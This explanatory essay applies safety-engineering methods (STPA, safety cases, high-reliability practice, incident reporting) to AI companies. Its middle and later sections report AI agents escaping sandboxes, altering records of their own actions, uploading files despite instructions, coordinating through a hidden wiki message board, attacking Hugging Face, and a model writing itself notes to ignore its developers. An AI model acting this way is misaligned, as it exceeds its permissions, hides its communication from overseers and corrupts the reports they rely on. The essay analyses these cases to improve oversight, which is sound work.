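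### Safety as a control problem

In the early 2000s Nancy Leveson proposed treating safety as a problem of control. A controller is a person, program or organisation that acts on a process and receives feedback about it. The controller chooses its actions using a process model, its picture of the process's current state. If that picture is wrong, an accident can happen even when the equipment is sound.

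At Three Mile Island, the operators were controllers, and cutting the emergency water was a control action. Their feedback was the water level in the pressurizer, which really was rising, so they mistakenly believed the reactor had plenty of water. An engineer who looks only for broken parts would focus on the stuck valve. An engineer using Leveson's approach would also ask how the operators could have known the water level in the core.

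Leveson and her colleague John Thomas turned this idea into Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis, or STPA. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, describe its four steps:

1. The analysts list the losses that the people affected would not accept and the hazards that could lead to them. They also draw a boundary around what they can control. Builders can put a fence around the roof they are repairing, for example, but not around the neighbour's.
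2. They draw the control structure, which shows who or what controls each process, by which actions, and with what feedback.
3. They take each control action and look for situations in which it would be unsafe. A controller might not give it, give it when it does harm, give it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or continue it for too long or too short a time.
4. They work out why a controller might do each of these things, then write requirements to prevent it.

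### An agent on call

An online pharmacy might let an AI agent respond to outages by restarting services, changing their settings and limiting incoming requests. The company's analysts would begin with four losses: patients can't order medicine, the company permanently loses prescriptions, medical records leak, or engineers lose control of their own systems. They would then identify hazards that could lead to each.

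| Hazard | Possible loss |
|---|---|
| The servers receive more requests than they can answer | Patients can't order medicine |
| Only one up-to-date copy of the prescriptions exists | Prescriptions disappear for good |
| A database accepts connections from outside the company | Medical records leak |
| The agent and an engineer change the same service without knowing it | Engineers lose control |

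None of these hazards is a loss yet. Having a single copy of the prescriptions does no harm until something happens to that copy.

The control structure has three levels. The on-call engineer, at the top, sets the agent's permissions, gives it a goal, receives its reports and can pause it. The agent, in the middle, sends commands to the services at the bottom and receives their logs, performance figures and automatic health checks as feedback. The engineer can also change the services directly, so they have two controllers, and either may lack information about what the other is doing.

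The analysts then go through the agent's control actions. They use limiting incoming requests as the example of an action that can stop too soon or last too long, because a restart is over quickly.

| Kind | Unsafe control action |
|---|---|
| Not given | The agent doesn't restart a service that stays overloaded after the original fault has ended |
| Wrongly given | The agent restarts the database that holds the only up-to-date copy of the prescriptions |
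| Badly timed | The agent restarts a service while an engineer is halfway through repairing it |
| Wrong duration | The agent lifts its limit on requests before the backlog has cleared |

As the table shows, a simple ban on restarts would not make the pharmacy safe, because it would prevent the second and third problems but guarantee the first.

Next the analysts look for reasons. Why would a competent agent restart the only good database? Perhaps an engineer paused the copying to the backup, to reduce the load. The health check tests only whether the backup responds, and it does. The agent concludes that there are two good copies and restarts the main database, which doesn't come back. Everything worked as designed up to the restart. The health check, like the valve light at Three Mile Island, doesn't measure what matters. This gives a design requirement:

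*Before passing on a command to restart a database, the harness must confirm that another copy is less than ten seconds old. If it can't confirm this, it must refuse the command.*

The harness makes the check, so safety doesn't depend on what the agent believes.

The badly timed restart has a different explanation. The engineer told her colleagues about the repair in a chat channel that the agent doesn't read. When the service stopped responding, the agent took her repair for a new fault. A second requirement deals with this:

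*Only one controller may change a service at a time. An engineer can take over at any moment, and the harness must then block the agent's commands within five seconds.*

The analysts must then repeat the steps, because each safeguard adds new control actions. For example, an engineer might take over a service and go to bed without handing it back, leaving the agent unable to restart it when it overloads. To prevent this, the takeover could expire after an hour unless she renews it. The switch must also run separately from the services it protects, or an outage could disable it.

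Removing the agent's permission to restart databases might be simpler, although a person would then have to do it, including at night. Leveson prefers removing a hazard to controlling it. *Unsafe at any AUC* explains that a redesign of this kind can reduce both risk and complexity, which partly answers Perrow's objection that safeguards make systems more complex.

Carlucci and colleagues applied the same steps to an imaginary but typical AI company, based on documents that real companies had published. One of their unsafe control actions is stopping an agent only after it has done harm. This can happen even when the monitor works perfectly, because the alert waits in a queue or the decision needs too many approvals. They question whether a 30-minute monitoring delay is short enough, given how fast agents act. An agent that acts every ten seconds would take 180 actions in that time.

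They also looked for gaps in the companies' published safety rules. The rules named somebody with authority to widen the use of an AI system before an audit, but nobody with authority to narrow it. A company may well have such a person and not mention it. Still, OpenAI did not stop its cybersecurity test after the alert of 27 June 2026, and this is the kind of missing control action that STPA leads analysts to consider.

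### How good is the evidence?

Shalaleh Rismani, a researcher at McGill University, led three of the main studies of these methods for AI. The earliest, *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2022), is based on interviews with 30 people who worked on the social and ethical risks of machine learning at six companies. Most liked the structure that FMEA and STPA could give to work they had done case by case, but they doubted that their employers would make time for it. One product manager thought companies would "need to hire an entirely new type of person".

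The participants, none of whom was an expert in safety engineering, were giving first impressions. The interviewer spent about five minutes introducing each method, with a car tyre or a surgical technique as the example, and about ten minutes discussing it. The participants knew their employers well, so the study is decent evidence about what would stop companies from using the methods. It offers little evidence that the methods prevent harm, which the participants wanted to see before trying STPA.

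*Beyond the ML Model* applied both methods to text-to-image tools at three stages: the preparation of training data, the combination of several models into a product, and a filmmaker's use of that product. FMEA yielded 22, 14 and 11 possible failures at these stages, and STPA yielded 22, 16 and 9 unsafe control actions, for a total of 47 each.

Both methods showed that a filter meant to remove foreign words might also remove new English words, including slang from particular social groups. But only STPA drew attention to how teams worked together. For example, the team responsible for ethics might send its requirements too late for the product team to use them.

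The researchers did the analysis themselves, and the same person led the work on both methods, so ideas from one could easily have carried over to the other. They checked the results against published research and counted some as new because they had not seen them discussed. A new result may be an important discovery or describe something that will never happen. Rismani and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to validate predictions of failures that have not occurred.

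*From Silos to Systems* extends the work to a warning system for sepsis in premature babies, an insulin pump that learns each patient's needs, and image generation for storyboards. The sepsis case shows most clearly why an analyst should look beyond the model, which could pass an accuracy test and still contribute to a death if a doctor misread its warnings or trusted them too much. The paper also adds a cause of accidents that STPA had not usually covered, in which an AI system's abilities change after an update and outgrow its safeguards. None of the three cases involved a general-purpose agent.

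Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, likewise found causal factors that an unstructured analysis may miss. The most practical evidence comes from ordinary software, in a Google trial that Mylius cites. Two engineers spent five months, part-time, applying STPA to the reliability of a service. Google concluded that if it had known about the defects they found earlier, it could probably have prevented at least four major incidents. Comparing the results with real incidents is a much better test than counting the items an analysis lists, but the relevant defect is easier to recognise after the incident has happened.

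To test hazard analysis fairly, researchers could give several teams the same system design before release. Some teams would use STPA, others FMEA, and others an ordinary discussion of the same length. After release, the researchers would compare each team's list of hazards with what went wrong. They would also have to count the predicted hazards that did not occur, since a team could otherwise score well by listing everything it could think of.

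Until somebody does this, it is premature to claim, as *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) does, that STPA's use is limited by the work it requires rather than by its value. Each analysis in the image study took 10 to 12 hours for one stage of one product, and a full analysis of an AI company would take far longer. AI can reduce that work. Carlucci and colleagues had a language model propose explanations for each unsafe action, though they warn that this can skew which explanations people consider. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* applies STPA to such AI tools, and the hazards it lists include an analysis steered by a doctored system description and a report released with unresolved errors.

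### Probabilities and safety cases

STPA gives analysts a list of dangers but not the likelihood of each one. Probabilistic risk assessment is meant to estimate that likelihood. Analysts break a possible disaster into steps, estimate the probability of each step and combine the estimates. According to Carlucci and colleagues, the organisation SaferAI has done this for criminals who use AI in cyberattacks. A standard catalogue already breaks such attacks into steps, and analysts can draw on decades of records.

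They think the method fails when the danger is losing control of the AI itself. There is no agreed list of steps leading to that outcome, no mature test of how inclined a model is to take them, and no past catastrophe to count. The probabilities would come from experts' judgement, and small disagreements about each step multiply. If a disaster needs five steps and each has a 10 percent chance of following the one before, the overall risk is 1 in 100,000. An expert who put each step at 20 percent would get about 1 in 3,000, and one who put each at 5 percent would get about 1 in 3 million. Changing the estimate for each step by a factor of two in either direction therefore produces overall risks that differ by a factor of about 1,000.

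This is a strong objection to using such a number to declare a system safe, but a weaker one to making the estimate at all, because the experts can see which step they disagree about and look for evidence there. According to *Unsafe at any AUC*, Leveson goes further and holds that these probabilities are unknowable. That is too sweeping, since the pharmacy could count how often its agent restarts the wrong service. A company with 200 unsafe control actions and time to deal with 20 has to judge likelihood somehow. Carlucci and colleagues chose not to rank the ones they found, because they lacked the data and didn't want to give a false impression of precision. That is honest, but it leaves the company with the difficult decision of which ones to address.

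A safety case is an organised argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It divides an overall claim into smaller ones that can be supported. The pharmacy might claim that its agent can't permanently destroy prescriptions. It would then have to test the agent's permissions to show that the agent can't delete the backups, and restore a backup to show that they work. Critics can challenge each claim separately, which is harder to do with a general assurance that the company takes safety seriously.

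Safety cases have two main weaknesses. First, their writers still have to judge how much risk is acceptable and how far to trust their tests, and a neat structure can make these judgements look firmer than they are. Second, the argument will look complete even if it omits a hazard nobody thought of. Mylius therefore thinks a safety case can't give high assurance unless its writers searched for hazards systematically. The AI companies' safety frameworks he examined in 2025 mentioned workshops and discussions with experts, but no systematic method. He also cites the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who doubts that companies will manage to produce high-assurance safety cases, because it is so hard to secure their systems and to rule out a scheming model.

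### The model or the system?

Roel Dobbe of Delft University of Technology, who co-wrote *From Silos to Systems*, criticises AI safety research for treating safety as a property of the model, as when researchers train it to refuse dangerous requests, score it on tests and add filters. *Unsafe at any AUC*, citing Dobbe, argues that in much of this work researchers confuse making a product function better with making it safe, and shift responsibility to front-line developers and users.

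The "AUC" in that paper's title is a common measure of how well a model sorts cases, and the title echoes Ralph Nader's 1965 book on car safety, *Unsafe at Any Speed*. Its authors argue that no score is enough to make a model safe, because safety depends on how people use the model. They describe software that helped decide which American patients should get extra care. The developers used the cost of a patient's treatment as a measure of how ill the patient was. But less is spent on Black patients than on white patients with equivalent conditions, so the software underestimated Black patients' needs, and predicting costs more accurately would not have helped.

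The paper is less convincing when it dismisses research on the dangers of future AI as a distraction. It treats the model as one component among many, but an agent is an unusual component because it can work against the others. In Leveson's terms, OpenAI's agents corrupted the feedback to their controllers when they altered records of their own actions. An analyst therefore has to ask what an agent might do to every channel that reports on it. Improving the model also helps. In a simulation of the incident involving Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic's newer models did less harm than Mythos 5. Dobbe is right that a model's good behaviour does not show that a product is safe, but ignoring the model's behaviour would be a similar mistake.

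*Unsafe at any AUC* also rejects the idea that famous disasters were unforeseeable. Before the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986, engineers had repeatedly warned against launching in the cold. The paper concludes that people usually know about the danger and don't act on it, but elsewhere it suggests that designers would probably have changed a system if they had foreseen its failure. Both things happen. Hazard analysis can help people who have not foreseen a danger, but it does little when an organisation has been warned and goes ahead.

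### Failures nobody has imagined

STPA can prevent some accidents that nobody has imagined, because a requirement can block a hazard whatever leads to it. The pharmacy's harness will block a restart of its only good database whether the agent misread a log, followed a malicious instruction or had a reason nobody would have guessed. The method also greatly shortens the search. Analysts with a thousand control actions have 4,000 questions to ask, rather than billions of possible combinations of parts to check. But the questions are hard to answer, because the analysts still have to imagine the circumstances in which an action would be unsafe. Carlucci and colleagues expect different analysts to produce different lists, so it is worth having more than one team do the analysis.

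Analysts applying the method to OpenAI's tests could have named the hazard as test agents reaching outside computers, then asked what would happen if nobody stopped a test after an alert. They would not have needed to predict an attack on Hugging Face. They would have been much less likely to discover the message board, because OpenAI meant to keep its sandboxes apart and a control diagram based on the design would have shown no connection between them. Perrow is right about this limit of the method. Analysts can't examine an interaction between parts they believe are separate. They also can't correct an assumption that everyone shares, such as Boeing's about how cracks would grow.

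A diagram also goes out of date. Carlucci and colleagues describe how a company might add exceptions to an agent's permissions, remove alerts that never seem to catch anything, and leave its review rules unchanged as the workload grows. Each decision is reasonable but weakens the controls, and a new model can suddenly make the old monitors unsuitable. They recommend tracking measures such as the age of each exception and the time between an alert and the response.

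Companies could also compare the diagram with records of what their systems do. If one part has communicated with another and the diagram has no line between them, an engineer should find out why. The first time an agent is known to have written a file to OpenAI's shared store, almost three months before the break-in at Hugging Face, would have been a connection missing from the diagram.

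## How would an AI company have to be run to keep accidents rare?

A line missing from a diagram is useful as a warning only if somebody asks about it, but organisations often get used to such anomalies. The American sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance in her 1996 book on the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*. People depart from a rule, nothing bad happens, and after enough repetitions they treat the departure as normal.

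### Getting used to warnings

Rubber O-rings sealed the joints in the shuttle's booster rockets. Engineers had found erosion in some of them after earlier flights and documented it openly. But every shuttle had come home, so they gradually came to treat some erosion as acceptable. On 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, argued on a conference call with NASA against launching the next morning, because they feared the seals could fail in freezing weather. By then, the burden of proof had shifted from those who wanted to launch to those who wanted to wait, and the engineers couldn't prove that launching was dangerous. *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff, killing all seven astronauts.

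The shuttle had flown 24 times without losing a crew, but a shuttle with a 1 in 25 chance of disaster on each flight would have had a 38 percent chance of doing the same.

According to Vaughan, the managers were experienced, followed their procedures and sincerely believed the launch was safe. An organisation can therefore drift towards disaster without anybody breaking a rule.

Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* that the same conditions exist at AI companies. They describe four mechanisms, beginning with production pressure, which makes safety work look like an obstacle and shifts the burden of proof onto whoever urges caution. They think this shift has already happened at AI companies, but three of the four works they cite for it date from 2018 or earlier, before these companies sold chatbots. Somewhat better evidence comes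 from Fortune (2025), which reported that Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, accused the company of leaning towards releasing a model unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger, though he was criticising a blog post rather than a particular release.

NASA's mistake with the O-rings was false assurance from prior success. An AI company makes the same mistake when it treats good test scores and an uneventful release as evidence that the next, more capable model will be safe. Structural secrecy is when information gets lost between departments even though nobody is hiding it. OpenAI is a good example, because the team that saw the agents' message board in May 2026 did not alert the leaders of the July response.

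The remaining mechanism is the erosion of independent oversight. Before the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, Boeing employees did much of the safety analysis on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), and FAA managers overruled their own engineers who raised concerns. AI companies likewise write most of their own safety rules and run most of their own tests, but they never had strong outside oversight to lose, and new laws are now adding some. Outside checks may be rare in safety research too. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) looked at ten alignment papers and found none that cited an independent replication or audit of its main claim, although ten is a very small sample.

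Barkett and colleagues admit that they "cannot offer a smoking gun". They studied three famous disasters, chosen because investigators had documented them well, so their cases can't show how often companies with the same habits avoid disaster. They also cite resignations by safety researchers and revisions of safety policies, but these could fit a company that is learning as well as one that is drifting. They suggest checking whether the revisions follow new safety information, which would point to learning, or competitors' moves, which would point to drift.

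In 2026, one AI company loosened its safety rules and another tightened them. In February, Anthropic withdrew a commitment to pause training if its models' capabilities outran its ability to control them, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Its reasoning was partly competitive, since it considered what would happen if one developer paused alone. In August, OpenAI tightened its rules because of what it had learned from the attack on Hugging Face. Researchers would have to study many more revisions to know whether companies more often loosen their rules because of competition or tighten them after incidents. For now, the paper is a good list of things to watch for, but only weak evidence that AI companies already resemble NASA in 1986.

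### Near misses and the right to stop

Some organisations resist this kind of drift. Dietterich (2018), in *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations*, proposed that AI systems and the people who run them should together work as a high-reliability organisation, and that nobody should deploy AI where this is impossible. He gave the example of police in South Wales, who used face recognition at 15 public events. They caught 234 wanted people but had 2,451 false alarms, so more than nine in ten alarms were wrong. Officers could cope with that if they had time to check each alarm, but not if a body camera raised the alarm while they were confronting somebody they believed to be armed.

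High-reliability organisations study their near misses, and treat a period with few of them as a sign that they may not be looking hard enough. OpenAI took a step towards this in September 2026 with *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. In *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, Fried and Sabin (2026) explain that any employee can flag a suspected case for the safety and alignment teams to review. OpenAI promises to publish straightforward cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within twelve. Complicated cases, which usually involve other companies, can take longer.

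The first six reports included cases that would have been easy to ignore. In one, agents told to use only local files uploaded a workbook to public websites so that other agents could fetch it. In another, an unreleased model wrote summaries of its work that included instructions to itself to ignore messages from its developers. OpenAI found 27 such summaries. Publishing these cases lets other developers look for the same behaviour before it hurts anyone.

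However, the process is voluntary, and OpenAI announced it only after outsiders had found a case. Researchers led by the Nightingale Collective discovered roughly 17,000 posts on a German software wiki that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). OpenAI's agents had been using the wiki as a message board, and the company acknowledged that it had not disclosed this. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* reports that OpenAI had seen the episode as a research finding, whereas the Hugging Face attack had security consequences for somebody else. The difference in harm is real, but a near miss by definition does little harm, and agents had also used a message board before attacking Hugging Face.

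The right to stop work is the clearest improvement. Under OpenAI's new 30-minute rule, staff should pause an activity unless they can show that a severe alert is false. This puts the burden of proof back on the people who want to continue, whereas before the *Challenger* launch it fell on those who wanted to delay.

Under this rule, an hour may pass before anybody has to stop, because OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) sets a target of 30 minutes for issuing an alert after the monitors detect something. It also matters who can stop a run alone. OpenAI pages its safety, security and research teams. Suppose each has a 90 percent chance of having somebody ready to act at 3 a.m., independently of the others. The chance that the run can't be stopped right away is then 0.1 percent if any one team can stop it, but about 27 percent if all three have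 to agree first.

OpenAI's technical report describes what may be the safer arrangement, in which staff who are paged can end an experiment. OpenAI is also building a way to end tests automatically if nobody answers. Dietterich went further and wanted AI systems to watch the people around them for overconfidence and complacency, and to be able to halt operations. Letting software stop a test is fairly safe, because a stopped test harms nobody. But judging whether a team is complacent is much harder than detecting that an agent has left its sandbox.

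Anyone on an aircraft carrier's deck can stop operations, but OpenAI's rule applies only to staff who receive severe alerts. It might not have helped the team that noticed the message board in May. A company that copied the carriers would let such a team stop the run at once and would not punish them for a false alarm.

OpenAI has shown that it can stop work larger than a test. After the attack, it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. On 18 August, its largest planned training run was still on hold while staff gathered more evidence that its models behaved as intended. The company reported great cost and delay. Its expanded monitoring also uses about 20 percent as much computing power as the model activity it monitors. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, called the pause a positive sign in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety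 standoff* (2026), and argued that the aim should be enough time to meet a reasonable standard, not a fixed delay. She is right, because a fixed pause can end before anyone has solved the problem.

### Experts and drills

Deferring to expertise is difficult when nobody knows whose expertise a problem needs. In June OpenAI's on-call staff worked out what the agents were doing but did not grasp how serious it was. OpenAI has since recognised that such behaviour doesn't clearly belong to either safety or security, and that a response may need people from several teams. It promises clearer rules on which teams must respond, who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. The rule on restarts may matter most, because the attack on Hugging Face followed a restart.

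Experts also need a way to appeal when they are overruled. OpenAI lets employees appeal to senior leadership if colleagues overrule them about disclosing an incident. That is better than nothing, but senior leaders are also the people under most pressure to release products. Barkett and colleagues recommend that companies answer safety objections in writing and send them up a separate chain of command. They also want safety staff to be able to delay a release even if the managers responsible for shipping it object. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group, by contrast, makes recommendations to the company's leadership.

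A company also cannot defer to experts who have left. Axios reported in August that Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, had recently left, as had Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams. According to an AI-generated summary in the OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), OpenAI also dissolved its Preparedness team, which monitored catastrophic risks, and gave its duties to other groups. This could spread expertise to where people need it or leave nobody with the time to use it, and outsiders can't easily tell which.

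Drills are the practice with the least public evidence. High-reliability organisations even rehearse quickly assembling a team for a problem nobody planned for. OpenAI's plan after the attack includes simulated attacks on its sandboxes, tripwires for agents, and automatic checks that its monitors work. These test the equipment, but the plan lists no exercises for the people who answer the alerts. The company may hold some without publishing them.

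Such an exercise would be easy to arrange. A company could replay the signs that OpenAI's staff saw on 27 June to a team at night, without telling them it is a drill, and measure how long somebody takes to pause the run. It could then repeat the drill with the most senior person out of reach. If the team spends two hours looking for someone with permission to pause the run, the company has found a delay that no test of a sandbox would reveal.

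### Learning from other companies' mistakes

Even a well-run company will see only some of the ways its models can fail, so it needs to hear about other companies' near misses. Aviation does this through NASA's confidential Aviation Safety Reporting System. Wei and Heim (2026), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, explain that pilots trust the system because NASA does not regulate airlines, removes identifying details from reports, and can offer some protection from liability. With certain exceptions, the FAA can't use a report to take action against anyone. The system has received more than two million reports.

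In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, less than 1 percent of reported safety incidents caused major harm and 82 percent caused none. A system that collected only incidents that caused major harm would have missed more than 99 percent of the reports.

When an aircraft crashes in the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates. The board is independent of the FAA and the industry and has no regulatory power. Airlines and manufacturers have a reason to cooperate, since taking part gives them access to the investigators' findings. The board publishes its findings in full, so competitors can use them too.

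Both arrangements keep punishment separate from learning. Wei and Heim found that a single reporting system rarely serves both purposes well, because people who expect a fine won't volunteer their mistakes. In a survey of healthcare providers, 72 percent of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if courts could not obtain the reports. Punishment still has a place, but it works better when a different agency handles it.

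A purely voluntary scheme like aviation's may well not attract every major AI developer. American railways set up a similar one, also run by NASA, but only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined, and some of those left because they thought it was ineffective. Wei and Heim worry that AI companies may be just as reluctant, since they compete fiercely and already disclose little about their models. Some of the FAA's other voluntary schemes also rely on labour unions, which are rare at AI companies.

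Making companies report can work better. A study of American laws that require companies to report data breaches to state authorities found that the laws reduced consumers' identity theft complaints by about 10 percent. But some of these laws exempted encrypted data, and companies then failed to report thefts in which the thief had also taken the encryption key. After states closed that loophole, complaints about breaches fell by 13 percent.

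### What the AI laws require

Governments have mostly begun by requiring AI companies to report serious incidents. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) describe the American state laws, and The Next Web describes the European code of practice, which OpenAI has signed.

| Rule | In force | Main duty |
|---|---|---|
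| EU code of practice | August 2025 | Report serious cybersecurity breaches within 5 days and other serious harm within 15 |
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Report critical safety incidents within 15 days |
| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | Report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois, SB 315 | January 2027 | Undergo an annual independent audit, from 2028 |

California and New York also require large developers to publish their safety frameworks, and California protects whistleblowers. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers critical incidents from detection to external reporting, so the laws are already part of how companies describe their work.

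A reporting deadline doesn't help with an incident that nobody has noticed. On 20 July, OpenAI traced the attack on Hugging Face to its own test, and it announced this the next day, well within even New York's limit. The long delay came earlier, when staff didn't recognise what the message board meant. Mandatory reporting also usually covers only serious harm. The message board in May was the most useful warning anyone had, but it had harmed nobody, so it probably would not have had to be reported.

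Reports under the European code go to the authorities rather than the public, so other developers learn from them only if the authorities pass on the lessons. A pilot, by contrast, can read about another airline's near miss. These reporting duties also don't create a body like the transportation board, which has its own investigators and can investigate without being invited. METR's proposal for independent investigations would fill part of this gap, but companies would have to agree to it or a legislature would have to require it.

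Illinois's audits are the most promising of these measures, because an auditor can examine a company before it has a serious incident. A good auditor might ask who can stop a test, how often anyone has, and what happened to them afterwards. But annual audits are infrequent for companies that replace their models within months. An auditor could also find all the paperwork complete and still miss the drift, since NASA's managers had followed their procedures too. And if the company chooses and pays its auditor, the auditor has a reason to be lenient, so Barkett and colleagues want the money to come from elsewhere.

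Penalties are small so far. New York's law applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and the maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, which is less than 0.2 percent of a covered company's annual revenue. Such a company may worry more about bad publicity than about the fine.

### Safety at speed

Airlines and nuclear navies developed these practices over decades, with stable technology, strict regulators and a willingness to put safety before output. AI companies are young, change their products every few months and compete to be first, so it is reasonable to doubt that they could adopt the same practices even if they wanted to.

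But aircraft carriers and airlines work under pressure as well. A carrier has to land aircraft that are running out of fuel, and airlines lose money on every delayed flight. Pressure also explains some of the worst failures at NASA and Boeing. The *Challenger* launch had already been delayed several times. Boeing made the 737 MAX by modifying the old 737 because Airbus had announced a competitor and designing a new aircraft would have been slower and more expensive. Both organisations had decades of experience, and Boeing had a regulator, so stability and regulation don't protect an organisation whose managers can overrule everyone who objects.

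The objection is stronger when it comes to experience. A carrier crew repeats much the same landing thousands of times, but staff at an AI company may have only a few months with each model. They can adopt the crew's right to stop work, near-miss reports and drills fairly quickly, but not its familiarity with the work. Staff therefore have reason to stop earlier and more often than an experienced crew would.

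Airlines also lose passengers after a crash, whereas much of the harm from the Hugging Face attack fell on a company other than OpenAI. OpenAI did delay its research, but that was its own choice, and a rival in the same position might choose differently.

AI companies have a large advantage over the operators of aircraft carriers and nuclear reactors because they can stop a training run at any moment without causing a crash or a meltdown. They lose only time, but they are competing to move quickly. Kai Chen, who leads research on OpenAI's alignment team, told Axios that the industry had not solved alignment and monitoring well enough to scale responsibly at maximum speed. A company that agrees and slows down alone may fall behind one that keeps going. If the law made every large developer pause under the same conditions, stopping would put each of them at much less of a disadvantage.
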